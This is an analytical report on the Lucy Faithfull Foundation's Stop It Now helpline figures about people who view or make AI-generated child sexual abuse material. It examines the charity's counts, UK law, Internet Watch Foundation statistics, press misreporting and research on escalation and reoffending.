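# What the Stop It Now helpline reports about people who view or make AI-generated sexual images of children

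## What the Stop It Now helpline is and whom it counts

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation is a UK child protection charity. It runs Stop It Now, an anonymous service that people can contact if sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children worry them, whether in themselves or in another person. Since 2023 the charity has reported that some people who contact the service view or make sexual images of children generated by artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2026 it said that the number of these people had doubled in a year.

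Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos that show the sexual abuse or sexualisation of anyone under 18. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with AI. The charity learns about people who use AI-generated CSAM mainly from what callers tell its advisers, so its findings depend on who calls and how it counts them.

### The charity and its approach

The charity dates from 1992 and takes its name from its founder, Baroness Lucy Faithfull. Its staff work with people who have sexually abused a child and people who fear they might, as well as with families, survivors and professionals. Police and courts mostly act after a child has come to harm, and only on the cases they hear about. According to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2024/25*, an estimated one in eight victims come to the attention of the authorities. Police also lack the capacity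 to keep up with online offending. *Trends and insights from a unique helpline preventing child sexual abuse* (Young, Wefers and George, 2025) reports that police had logged 33,000 people accessing indecent images and were arresting about 9,000 a year. The charity concludes that arrests alone will not protect children, and that someone also has to persuade people to stop offending or never to start. Young and colleagues acknowledge a common belief that offenders cannot change, which they say makes policymakers reluctant to fund this work.

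Fran Henry, a survivor of child sexual abuse, founded the first Stop It Now project in the United States in 1992. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation opened the UK and Ireland helpline in 2002 with money from the UK government. Sister projects now run in the Netherlands, Belgium and Australia.

### What happens when someone calls

The helpline is free to call on 0808 1000 900. Stop It Now's *Helpline* page lists its hours as 9am to 9pm Monday to Thursday and 9am to 5pm on Friday. People can also use a live chat, which opens for a few hours each weekday, or send an email and wait five to seven working days for an answer. In the charity's statistics, a "caller" may have phoned, used the live chat or emailed.

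In 2002 one member of staff answered the helpline for a few hours a day. By February 2025 it had 32 advisers, with backgrounds in the police, probation, children's services, psychology and health. Every shift also had a duty manager. A first call lasts up to 45 minutes and later ones up to 30.

Callers do not have to give a name. The service scrambles phone numbers and email addresses so that advisers never see them, and staff cannot see the IP addresses of people using the chat. Advisers explain at the start of a call that confidentiality has a limit. If a caller gives identifying information and also discloses a crime or a risk of harm to anyone, the charity passes the information on, according to *Signposting to our helpline*, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's guidance for other organisations. Young and colleagues describe the rule on past offences a little more narrowly, saying it applies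 to offences that the police do not already know about.

A caller who stays anonymous can describe a continuing offence without triggering a report to the police. The charity chose this policy because it believes people would otherwise not call. Anonymity also means that a disclosure, which is what a person tells an adviser about their own behaviour, usually goes unverified. The adviser has no device to examine and no police file to check it against.

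Advisers adapt their help to the caller's situation. People who have just been arrested for online offences are often suicidal, so the adviser starts with their safety and wellbeing, then moves on to practical measures such as restricting internet use. Later, often over several calls, they discuss why the person was looking at sexual images of children and what triggered it. A caller worried about a partner might instead get help with a family safety plan, or an explanation of what the police and children's services will do. Advisers try to end every contact with at least one agreed action that protects a child.

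Advisers also point callers to the self-help material on the Stop It Now website, which anyone can use without calling. One set of modules, Get Help, is for people worried about online behaviour and covers managing emotions and fantasies, challenging the justifications people give themselves, and the effect on victims. Another, Get Support, deals with thoughts and behaviour that do not involve the internet. The modules matter most for people unknown to the authorities, because the charity cannot refer them to face-to-face services. Callers can book regular call-backs for help with the material.

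The charity reports that 98% of the people it helped in 2024/25 agreed to at least one protective action, and that 96% of repeat callers said they had carried out what they agreed. The second figure is self-reported and excludes people who never called again. NatCen Social Research conducted an external evaluation of the helpline in 2014 through interviews, focus groups and questionnaires. Stop It Now's *Our impact* page describes the findings as "overwhelmingly positive". Participants who had offended said they felt more in control of their thoughts and behaviour, but this was also self-reported. A larger external evaluation began in December 2024, with follow-up calls three weeks after a person's first contact.

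### Who the callers are

In 2024/25, 52% of callers were adults worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children. A further 26% were worried about another adult. Professionals seeking advice made up 9%, and parents, carers and others worried about a child's sexual behaviour made up 7%. The rest were mainly survivors, people who feared that their child had been abused, and callers outside the service's remit.

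Few of the people who call about themselves do so before committing an offence. In 2024/25, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation counted 475 callers who said they had not harmed a child but were concerned about their thoughts and the risk of a contact offence, and 264 who were concerned about risky online behaviour. These two groups made up 18% of the callers concerned about themselves.

Police give the helpline's details to people under investigation, which strongly affects who calls. Young and colleagues report that in 2023/24 only about 12% of callers concerned about their online behaviour were unknown to the authorities when they first made contact, so most of what advisers hear about online offending comes from people who have already been caught. These callers have less to hide about the offence itself, but perhaps more reason to present it favourably. People who offend undetected and don't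 want to stop are largely missing from the sample.

### Helpline callers and website users

The charity publishes two very different numbers, and press reports often confuse them. In 2024/25, the helpline's advisers dealt with 8,435 people, who made 19,161 contacts. For calendar year 2025, the charity counts more than 330,000 people across Stop It Now as a whole. Nearly all of the difference comes from people using online self-help, whom the charity counts through website data.

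The two figures suggest that about one person in forty spoke or wrote to an adviser. This ratio is rough because the two periods overlap by only three months, and because the helpline figure includes professionals, survivors and people with concerns unrelated to the internet, whereas the larger total is for concerns about online sexual behaviour towards children. The gap was similar in Northern Ireland in 2025, when 83 people made contact by phone or chat and more than 6,500 used the website, according to 4NI's *New campaign aims to combat online child abuse*.

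Fox (2023), in *Charity film urges child sex abuse viewers to stop and contact helpline*, a report for the *Independent*, did not separate helpline users from website visitors and wrote that more than 270,000 people had accessed the helpline. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *LFF annual report 2022 2023* says the helpline helped 8,614 people in 2022/23, so the article overstated its reach about thirtyfold. Newman, Efthymiadou and colleagues, in *The impact of a public health campaign*, count the two groups separately, listing 11,190 unique callers and 109,432 new website visitors for the Stop It Now campaign of 2015 to 2018.

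The count of website users is much less informative than the count of callers. A user may have worked through every module or read one page and left, and someone who visits on both a phone and a laptop can count twice. Some users arrive through a warning message on a pornography site or search engine. Using the website does not involve telling an adviser anything, so the large total cannot be used to estimate how many people use AI to view or make CSAM. Disclosures about AI come from the much smaller group who contact an adviser.

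The helpline's own number has a different weakness. It depends on how many calls the staff can take, so a flat total is poor evidence that demand is flat. In 2024/25, 5,135 callers failed to get through at the first attempt, and 55% of them succeeded later. (Young and colleagues write that just under half of all people who try to call never get through, but the charity's accounts suggest that this figure applies only to those who failed at the first attempt.) The number of people helped fell slightly that year, from 8,774 to 8,435. The charity put this down partly to faults after an upgrade of the phone system and the launch of a new website.

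### The yearly totals

The totals for the whole service, helpline and self-help together, are as follows.

| Calendar year | People using Stop It Now | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 276,414 | up 67% |
| 2023 | 217,889 | down 21% |
| 2024 | more than 275,000 | up 26% |
| 2025 | 330,610 | up 20% |

The 2022 figure comes from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Number of people seeking support about online child sexual abuse triples*, which compares it with the first year of the pandemic. The charity's *A call to end AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2024) gives the next total, without comparing it to the year before. Its *When porn becomes a problem* (2025) gives the rounded total for 2024 and the 26% rise. Oak's *Suffolk charity calls for earlier education as online child safety concerns rise* (2026) gives the exact number for 2025.

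The total has not risen by similar amounts each year, although the Lucy Faithfull Foundation said "Year after year, we see similar increases" when it announced the 2025 total in March 2026. The total fell by more than 58,000 in 2023, and the 26% rise in 2024 only returned it to roughly its 2022 level. Between 2022 and 2025 it grew by 20%, or about 6% a year.

The charity's wording gives no sign that a change of definition caused the drop. In each year it describes people who used the helpline or the online self-help over concerns about online sexual behaviour towards children. Planet Radio's *Campaign tackling online child sexual abuse launches in Cornwall* similarly describes the 2023 figure as people who visited the Get Help website or called the helpline. The fall must be almost entirely in website users, since the helpline advises fewer than 9,000 people a year and its numbers rose slightly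 at the time. Yet visitors to all the charity's websites increased by 13% in 2023/24, to almost 1.3 million, according to the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2023/24*. The totals don't show why self-help use fell. Perhaps fewer people reached the self-help pages from warning messages that year, or perhaps the software counted them differently.

Young and colleagues report that Get Help alone has over 400,000 users a year, far more than the charity's 2024 total for the entire service. This is probably because the 2024 total covers people in the UK, while anyone in the world can open the Get Help modules, though the charity does not say so explicitly. Year-on-year comparisons are safest using figures from the same series.

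### Three kinds of AI-generated CSAM, and the law that covers them

Someone can make AI-generated CSAM by manipulating an existing abuse image, so that a child who has already suffered abuse appears in new material, or by sexualising an ordinary photograph of a child. Both kinds have an identifiable victim. Other material is wholly synthetic and shows a child who does not exist. Dan Sexton, chief technical officer of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the UK charity that finds, assesses and helps remove CSAM online, said in its 2024 statement that offenders were already producing new imagery of children who had suffered abuse in real life.

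The criminal law covered all three before generative AI existed, because the main offences depend on what a picture looks like and hardly at all on how someone made it. In England and Wales, the central statute is the Protection of Children Act 1978, which makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child. In 1994 Parliament extended it to "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, whether made by computer graphics or in any other way. If the image gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the law treats that person as a child, and prosecutors do not need to find a real one. The Act covers manipulated abuse images, sexualised photographs, and synthetic pictures realistic enough to pass for photographs. Section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 also makes it an offence to possess such images.

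Synthetic pictures that look like drawings or cartoons come under section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. A prohibited image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive or otherwise obscene, and must show sexual content listed in the Act, which is a higher threshold than the one for photographs, which need only be indecent. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, compared with five for possessing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph and ten for making one.

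"Making" has a broader meaning in these cases than in everyday speech. The Court of Appeal has held that a person who knowingly downloads an indecent image, or opens it on a screen, makes a copy and so makes the image. A caller charged with making indecent images may therefore never have produced a picture, with AI or otherwise.

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own laws on indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, and the 2009 offence applies in Northern Ireland but not in Scotland. In February 2024, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation told the public that creating, viewing or sharing sexual images of under-18s is illegal even when AI produced them. This was right, subject to those differences and the higher threshold for drawn images. In a survey the charity published the same day, 88% of UK adults thought such images should be illegal, but 40% thought they were legal or were unsure.

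## What the charity has reported about AI use since 2023

The charity began warning about AI-generated CSAM in 2023, without any figures from the helpline. In February 2024 it first said that callers were viewing such material, and in January 2026 it said that the number who disclosed using AI had doubled in a year. It gave no number of people in any of these statements. Its annual report for 2024/25 does give a count, with only 112 people mentioning AI to an adviser by phone or live chat that year.

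### The first statements

In 2023 BBC News investigated the sale of lifelike AI-made sexual images of children and invited Deborah Denis, the charity's chief executive, to comment. Denis wrote afterwards that the findings were shocking but not surprising, because in the charity's experience some people who want to abuse children will use whatever technology is available. One risk, Denis wrote, is that sexual fantasy about children reinforces a person's attraction to something illegal and abusive. This warning drew on what the charity knew about older forms of offending. Denis also wanted technology companies to build in child safety from the start, which had not happened with the early internet. The article's only figure for people seeking help was about 270,000 people who had used Stop It Now's resources the year before over online behaviour of every kind, and Denis did not say whether any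 of them had used AI.

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation first reported AI use among helpline callers on 15 February 2024, when it launched a campaign about AI. Donald Findlater, then director of the helpline, said that advisers dealt with hundreds of people every week who wanted to stop viewing sexual images of under-18s, and that these callers included people viewing AI-generated CSAM. He did not say how many of them were viewing AI-generated material.

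The charity gave journalists a little more detail. According to the BBC's *Offenders confused about ethics of AI child sex abuse*, it said that few callers blamed AI images for what they had done, but that more were starting to. This count would leave out callers who had viewed AI-generated CSAM but did not give it as a reason for their offence. The charity did not give the number of callers or the period of the increase, so its statement can't be combined with later figures to track change over time.

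### The count for 2024/25

In its annual report for April 2024 to March 2025, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation says that 6,146 people phoned the helpline or used its live chat, and that 112 of them (1.8%) mentioned AI. These figures leave out those who only sent emails, probably about 2,300 people.

Not all of the 112 are users of AI-generated CSAM, because they include people calling about someone else and a person can mention AI without having used it. The charity recorded 86 mentions among adults worried about their own thoughts or behaviour. It reports this as 1% of all phone and chat callers, which understates how common such mentions were among these adults. They made up 52% of callers in general. If the same share applied to phone and chat, there were about 3,200 of them, and the 86 were nearly 3% of that group.

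The charity also lists what else these callers had done online, but its labels don't quite match its figures. It says the list describes people concerned about their own behaviour, of whom 88%, or 98 people, had accessed sexual images of under-18s. That is more than the 86 people in that group. The 98 people are 88% of 112, and the other percentages also fit a base of 112. Perhaps advisers record the behaviour of the person a call is about, whoever makes the call. If so, 48 of the 112 had a problem with legal pornography, 43 had viewed illegal drawn or animated material, 31 had communicated sexually with a child online and 23 had communicated sexually with another adult about a child. One person can appear in several of these groups.

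The charity adds that 28%, or about 31 of 112 people, were not known to the authorities. That is more than double the 12% that Young and colleagues reported for callers concerned about their online behaviour in 2023/24. People who use AI may be less likely to have been caught, or they may be less sure whether they are breaking the law and so call sooner. The numbers are too small to choose between these explanations.

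### The doubling

On 16 January 2026, Vicky Young, the head of the helpline, said that the number of people telling it about "their own use of AI" to view and create child sexual abuse material (CSAM) had doubled in the last year. Her statement appeared in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), an Internet Watch Foundation press release about the IWF's figures for 2025. The statement gives no number for either year and does not separate people who view the images from people who make them.

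Young's doubling has no starting figure, so it could be a rise from 20 people to 40 or from 400 to 800. The larger rise is very unlikely, because the annual report for 2024/25 records only 86 mentions of AI by adults worried about themselves. The report can't provide the starting figure, because it counts mentions of AI, while Young counted people's own use, and because its year runs from April to March.

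A rough estimate of the scale assumes that Young was comparing 2025 with 2024, that all 86 mentions were disclosures of the caller's own use, and that disclosures ran at a steady rate through 2024 and at twice that rate through 2025. The financial year covers nine months of 2024 and three of 2025, so 86 disclosures in it would mean about 69 in 2024 and 138 in 2025. The true figures could easily be lower, since some of the 86 may have mentioned AI without using it. At this scale, chance is a poor explanation for the rise, because a yearly count of about 70 would normally vary by only eight or so. A rise from 10 to 20 would be much weaker evidence of a real increase.

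The number of disclosures also depends on how many people advisers speak to. The charity did not publish the helpline's number of contacts alongside the doubling in disclosures, so the following figures are illustrations. Stop It Now's total for 2025 rose by 20%, but website users made up nearly all of that total. If helpline contacts had also risen by 20%, the share of callers disclosing AI use would have grown by a factor of about 1.67 (2 ÷ 1.2). If contacts had risen by 4%, the factor would be about 1.9. The number of people helped fell by about 4% in 2024/25, and if it fell by as much again, the share slightly more than doubled. A busier helpline could therefore explain only a small part of the increase.

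Changes in what advisers ask are a more serious problem for the comparison. Since the external evaluation began in December 2024, advisers have asked people a series of questions at the start and end of their first contact and recorded the answers. The charity says the questions gave advisers "vital insight" into callers' sexual behaviour. Advisers did this throughout 2025 but for only about a month of 2024, so they gathered information differently in the two years that Young seems to have compared. The charity has not said whether any of the questions concern AI. Even if none do, an adviser who asks everyone about their behaviour will probably hear about AI more often than one who waits for the caller to bring it up.

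Callers may also have become more willing to mention AI use. In the charity's February 2024 survey, 70% of UK adults did not know that people were already using AI to make sexual images of under-18s. By 2025, after two years of news coverage and campaigns, and after the charity had added messages about AI to its self-help modules, a caller was more likely to know that this was a recognised problem and illegal. Someone who would have told an adviser only about "images" in 2023 might have said in 2025 that some were AI-generated.

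More arrests could also have had an effect, because police give the helpline's details to the people they investigate. Helen Rance of the National Crime Agency, quoted in the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), said that police were arresting nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse. Young and colleagues had put arrests for accessing indecent images at about 9,000 a year, or 750 a month. Rance's figure covers a wider set of offences, so the true increase may be smaller than the one-third difference between these figures. Even a one-third rise in callers referred by police would be far too small to double the number who disclose AI use, unless the people arrested were also more likely to have used AI than before.

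More callers probably were using AI. The IWF's analysts believe that more offenders took it up in 2025 as video tools improved, and this trend very likely extended to people who call the helpline. But the timing of the change in questioning prevents a clean comparison, and the change could account for a good part of the increase.

### How newspapers reported it

Young was describing what people tell the helpline. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* turned this into a claim that the charity had seen "the number of people using AI to view and make abuse images" double. The same sentence appears in the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* and in *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) in Malaysia's The Star. The three reports probably all took it from one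 news agency and so don't confirm it independently.

The newspapers' wording leaves out that people told the helpline about their AI use. A reader would reasonably conclude that the charity had found twice as much AI use among offenders or in the population at large, which it has no means of measuring. Young's sentence would still be true if the number of users in the country had stayed the same and twice as many of them had decided to call, but the newspapers' version would then be false.

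### The 91% figure

In the same statement, Young said that 91% of the people who reported accessing AI-generated images had also seen images of real children that were not made with AI. Young took this as evidence that viewing AI images is linked to other online sexual offending against children.

Out of 100 callers who had accessed AI images, 91 would also have seen non-AI images, and nine would have seen only AI images or admitted only to those. The 91% figure doesn't show which type callers saw first. Some may have viewed images of real children for years and added AI images when these became available. Others may have started with AI images and moved on to non-AI ones, or come across both on the same site in the same week.

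The percentage of AI users who have also seen non-AI images doesn't show what share of CSAM viewers use AI. Suppose that 100 callers in a year had seen AI images, that 91 of them had also seen non-AI images, and that 2,000 callers in total had seen non-AI images. Then 91% of the callers who had seen AI images would have seen non-AI images too, but under 5% of those who had seen non-AI images would have seen AI images. The 2,000 is invented, but the annual report also suggests that AI users are a small minority of callers.

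The 91% figure leaves out people who never seek help, and they may well differ from those who do. Most callers with online offences contact the helpline after the police have found them. People who have both kinds of image may be easier to catch than people who make AI images alone at home, because they probably have more illegal files and more contact with other offenders. If so, the helpline hears from too few people who use only AI, and 91% is too high for AI users in general. The figure could also be too low, if some callers admit only to AI images because they think these sound less serious.

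Callers who believe they have viewed only AI images may have viewed photographs of real abuse. The BBC noted that people sometimes label or advertise real abuse images as AI-made, and that the difference is becoming harder to spot.

The 91% can't be read as a rise from the 88% in the annual report, because the two figures measure different things. The 88% is the share of people mentioning AI who had accessed sexual images of under-18s, and the charity does not say whether AI images count towards it. The 91% is the share of people who had accessed AI images who had also accessed non-AI ones. The charity has also not published how many people the 91% is based on. Ten people out of eleven would give 91%, and even with 100 people the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

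### Comparison with the IWF's counts

Young said that the helpline could "corroborate" the increase in AI-generated sexual images of children that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had found. Unlike the IWF, which counts material, the helpline counts people. One person can make thousands of images, and the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes creators who generate large sets showing the same child. A single image can also have thousands of viewers. The IWF also works internationally, while the helpline mainly serves the UK and Ireland.

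The size of the increase the IWF reports depends heavily on what it counts. Its January press release gave 3,440 AI videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and its March report revised the 2025 figure to 3,443. Videos and still images together came to 8,029, only 14% more than the year before. Stills must therefore have fallen, from roughly 7,000 in 2024, as the 14% rise implies, to 4,586 in 2025. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, which covers the IWF's annual report, uses the number of reports, each of which can contain many images.

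| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | about 265 times as many |
| AI still images | roughly 7,000 | 4,586 | down about 35% |
| AI videos and stills together | roughly 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Reports of AI-generated imagery | | | up 154% |

The number of stills then rose again. In October 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) announced in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* that analysts had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the totals as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025. The 2025 figure is slightly below the IWF's earlier total for that year.

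AI still accounts for a small share of both organisations' figures. AI-generated stills made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, and about 2% of the helpline's phone and chat callers mentioned AI in 2024/25.

The helpline's figures give the IWF's finding limited support. The helpline's advisers gather information from conversations, and the IWF's analysts gather it separately from the internet, so an error in one organisation's counts would not carry over to the other's. If more people were using AI to make and view CSAM, both organisations' counts should rise, and in 2025 most of them did. The counts agree only in direction. A doubling of callers can't confirm a 265-fold rise in videos, and it fits poorly with a fall of a third in stills. Publicity may also raise both organisations' counts at once, by prompting callers to mention AI and members of the public to report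 it. Police records of how many arrested people had AI-generated CSAM on their devices would be a better check on the helpline's figure, because they would count people without relying on what those people chose to say.

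## What callers say, and whether AI images lead to further offending

The charity relies on callers' own accounts and its longer experience with other online offenders to explain why people use AI-generated CSAM and what they do afterwards, because the helpline's counts don't show this. It warns that AI images are a gateway to further offending. Research supports parts of this warning, but nearly all of that research concerns images made without AI.

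### Four contacts from early 2024

In February 2024 the charity described four contacts to the BBC. One was "Neil", a 43-year-old IT worker who called for help understanding his thoughts after police arrested him for making indecent images of children with AI. He denied any sexual attraction to children, and said he would never view images of real ones and had acted out of fascination with the technology. The advisers reminded him that the images were illegal whether or not the children existed.

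Two women called about their partners. One had discovered that her 26-year-old partner viewed AI-generated CSAM. The BBC's wording leaves it unclear whether she or her partner considered this not serious because the pictures "aren't real". He has since asked for help himself. The other woman, a teacher, said the images her 37-year-old partner was viewing seemed illegal, but neither she nor her partner was sure. The fourth contact came from a father whose 12-year-old son had used an AI app to make inappropriate pictures of friends and had then searched online for sexual images of teenagers.

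Donald Findlater, then director of the helpline, said that some offenders think this material is acceptable because it harms no children. He called this view dangerous and wrong. Only some of the four accounts reflect it. The remark that the pictures "aren't real" expresses it directly. The teacher and her partner were unsure about the law, which is different from thinking the images harmless. Neil did distinguish AI images from real ones, but his main defence was that he felt no attraction. The belief could not apply in the boy's case, because the pictures showed his friends.

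The charity chose these accounts to launch a campaign, so they show that some callers hold such beliefs, but not how common the beliefs are. Neil had also been arrested, which may have influenced how he explained his behaviour.

### The 2024 survey of the public

The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's survey of UK adults came out at the same time, and Nordot reports that it covered over 2,500 people. In the survey, 66% were concerned about advances in AI, although 70% did not know that people were already using it to make such images.

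Of the respondents, 88% wanted the images to be illegal and 40% were unsure or wrong about the law. Those figures add up to 128%, so at least 28% of respondents must have wanted a ban without knowing that one already existed. That is at least seven in ten of those who were unsure or wrong. Many members of the public shared the teacher's uncertainty about the law, but probably few thought the images were acceptable.

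The 40% combines people who didn't know with people who gave the wrong answer, so the share who believed the images were legal could be much smaller. The respondents were ordinary adults, and people who view CSAM may have different beliefs. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review of the harms of such images, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) suggest that uncertainty about the law could make users feel less accountable. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

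### Who contacted the helpline in 2025

In March 2026 the Lucy Faithfull Foundation reported how the public pictures someone who views sexual images of children or has sexual conversations with children online. Half of respondents imagined a loner or someone on the margins of society, 46% imagined someone middle-aged, and only 24% associated these offences with people under 25. The charity said that few of its callers fit the stereotype, and that people who don't recognise themselves in it put off asking for help.

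Particle.news' *Police Report Record Monthly Arrests* gives figures for 3,427 people who contacted the helpline in 2025. Of these, 21% were under 25, 34% had a spouse or partner, and 26% had children. The helpline advised 8,435 people in 2024/25, so the 3,427 are probably a subgroup, perhaps those with concerns about online behaviour.

The age figure supports the charity's point well, since people aged 18 to 24 make up only about a tenth of UK adults. The relationship figure supports it less, because more than half of UK adults live with a partner and only 34% of these callers had one, unless advisers failed to record the status of many of them. The figures describe helpline users in general, so they don't show whether those who use AI are younger or more often single than the rest.

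### How the charity explains the behaviour

Much of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's explanation starts with legal pornography. People tell advisers that they have become desensitised and need more extreme content for the same gratification, which the charity says can include CSAM. "Sam", a married father of two whom police arrested in 2022, said he was addicted to pornography for decades before he began viewing sexual images of children. Young and colleagues describe a similar case, "Mohammed", 35, who was not known to the police. He was lonely because he and his partner worked different shifts, and he watched adult pornography for several hours a day. He grew bored with it, moved to more extreme content and eventually downloaded indecent images of teenage girls. He denied a sexual interest in children.

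Other callers have been attracted to children for as long as they can remember. "Mark", aged 23, used the live chat because he was distressed by his attraction to young girls. His adviser helped him avoid situations that led him to fantasise about them, and he reported fantasising less often. This approach follows from the charity's view that fantasy strengthens attraction. Denis applied that view to AI images in 2023, in *CEO Deborah Denis appears on BBC News*.

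The charity also says that people who view CSAM are not always sexually attracted to children, and other research supports this. *Identity under threat* cites studies in which 49.4%, 60% and 85% of CSAM users had a paedophilic interest, meaning a sexual interest in prepubescent children. The figures vary widely because the studies used different methods and groups of people. Other motives include curiosity, the thrill of something forbidden, and escape from stress. Protect Children's *2KNOW*, which draws on an anonymous survey of people searching for CSAM on the dark web, adds that some respondents were trying to process their own trauma.

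The charity's best evidence on pathways is a study that Findlater and Alexandra Bailey, the charity's head of psychology, wrote with university researchers. In *Accessing child sexual abuse material*, Wortley, Findlater and colleagues (2024) gave a detailed questionnaire to 75 men who had viewed CSAM, were living in the community and had volunteered for a treatment programme. Their slides on the project, *The Modus Operandi of Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, give the answers in more detail and report that 20 of the men also gave interviews.

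| What the men reported | Share |
|---|---|
| **How they first came across CSAM** (more than one answer allowed) | |
| Curiosity after viewing adult pornography | 51% |
| Curiosity after viewing "barely legal" pornography | 43% |
| By accident on another site | 40% |
| Sought it from the start | 8% |
| **How their interest developed** | |
| Gradually became more sexually interested | 52% |
| Never had a sexual interest in it | 29% |
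| Sexually interested from the start | 9% |
| Gradually became less interested | 8% |

These answers match what callers tell the helpline. Few of the men said they had set out to find CSAM, and about half said their interest grew as they viewed it. The most common trigger was being alone in the house (61%), followed by viewing adult pornography (56%).

But the men had reasons to answer this way. Wortley and colleagues acknowledge that all of them had been caught and had volunteered for treatment, and that some may have wanted to make a good impression or ease their guilt. A man who says he stumbled on CSAM appears less blameworthy than one who went looking for it. The study also had no comparison group of people who watch pornography but never view CSAM, so it can't show how many pornography users escalate. The proportion could be very small even if most CSAM offenders started with pornography.

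The study does not cover AI either. Only 5% of the men had used a smartphone to view CSAM, which suggests that much of their offending happened years before AI image generators existed. In the helpline's own count for 2024/25, which is more relevant, 48 of the 112 people who mentioned AI had a problem with legal pornography. That fits the escalation account for many of them, but it doesn't show whether the pornography problem came first.

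### The gateway claim

The BBC reported the charity's view that AI images are "acting as a gateway" without setting out the reasoning. Ó Ciardha and colleagues give a fuller version. They describe two kinds of people who might be drawn in: pornography users whose tastes are escalating, and people with a long-standing sexual interest in children whose conscience or fear of the law has so far held them back. Followed through to contact abuse, the argument has four steps:

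1. The person starts viewing AI-generated CSAM because it seems safer, more lawful or less harmful than images of real abuse.
2. Repeated viewing strengthens their fantasies and dulls their reaction to the material.
3. They move on to images of real children.
4. They try to abuse a child, online or in person.

There is a little direct evidence for the first step. Neil said he had made AI images but would never view real ones, and other callers expressed similar confusion. These statements are unverified and come from a few people, but they show that some users see AI images as a separate and more acceptable category.

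The evidence for the second step comes from older material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which some compulsive pornography users sought increasingly novel or taboo content, and studies of CSAM offenders who justified their behaviour by playing down the harm. They say research on AI-generated CSAM is still emerging, and evidence of a direct link between such justifications and the risk of offending is "scant".

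Some evidence on the third step concerns AI images, but none of it establishes the order of events. The helpline's 91% figure shows only that most callers who had accessed AI images had also seen non-AI images. Protect Children also asked about AI in a dark web survey, which Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, published as *Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* (2026). A summary from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, reports that three in ten respondents had viewed AI-generated CSAM and that three in five could not tell it apart from other material. All respondents were already looking for CSAM, so the survey can't show whether AI images led them to start. It does suggest that some people may move between AI images and photographs of real abuse without knowing it.

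Ó Ciardha and colleagues quote a 2024 Internet Watch Foundation report on users who discussed sharing AI images with people who had not offended, in order to lead them to images of real abuse. These discussions are direct evidence that some offenders intend this, but they don't show how often it works.

Official bodies have linked AI images to contact offending with more confidence than the public evidence allows. In December 2023 Graeme Biggar, head of the National Crime Agency, said that viewing these images, "whether real or AI-generated", materially increases the risk that offenders will go on to abuse children themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) also lists an increased risk of contact offending among the harms of AI images. The closest support that Ó Ciardha and colleagues offer is an earlier dark web survey, in which people who viewed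 CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. The survey was not about AI images, and people who already wanted contact may have viewed more.

### Findlater's argument about fantasy

In support of the gateway claim, Findlater told the BBC that among people convicted of sexual crimes, nothing predicts reoffending better than deviant sexual fantasy, and that feeding the fantasy therefore makes harm to children more likely.

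Findlater's statement about prediction is nearly right, but it leaves out antisocial orientation, which is roughly a general tendency to break rules and laws. *An Efficient Measure of Sexual Interest in Children* calls sexual interest in children "one of the best predictors" of sexual reoffending. *Validating the Screening Scale of Pedophilic Crime Scene Behavior* describes a consensus that the best predictors fall into two groups, sexual deviance and antisocial orientation. *Sex Offender Recidivism*, a review of more than 70 years of research, also notes that some of the most robust predictors of sexual reoffending also predict reoffending among offenders in general.

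Studies that measure fantasy find a moderate link with reoffending. *Validating the Utility of the Wilson Sex Fantasy Questionnaire* describes a study of 495 men who had sexually offended against children. If one man who reoffended and one who did not were picked at random, the reoffender would have the higher fantasy score about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In another sample, of 218 men, the correlation between fantasy and reoffending was 0.24. Both scores covered how often the men fantasised about many themes, including ordinary intimate ones, so they are weak evidence about deviant fantasy in particular.

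Results from a larger sample are mixed. *Understanding the Latent Structure of Dynamic Risk* covers 1,289 men over an average of 12.3 years after release, during which 16.9% reoffended sexually. Assessors' ratings of deviant sexual preference significantly predicted reoffending when made after treatment, but not when made before it. A "sexually deviant lifestyle" was among the most consistent predictors, along with substance abuse and poor compliance with supervision.

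Findlater's conclusion also depends on fantasy being a cause of offending and on AI images increasing fantasy. A factor can predict offending without causing it. The same study found that men whose ratings improved, including on deviant preference, reoffended less. This is consistent with a causal role, but these men may have changed in other ways. None of these studies measured how AI images affect fantasy.

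### How often image offenders go on to contact abuse

Most people convicted of CSAM offences are not later convicted of contact abuse. *Recidivism rates among online child sexual exploitation material offenders (2025)* combines 21 studies of 15,077 people. Over about four years, 3.41% were recorded as committing any further sexual offence, 3.05% another online image offence and 0.66% a contact sexual offence. The results varied widely between studies.

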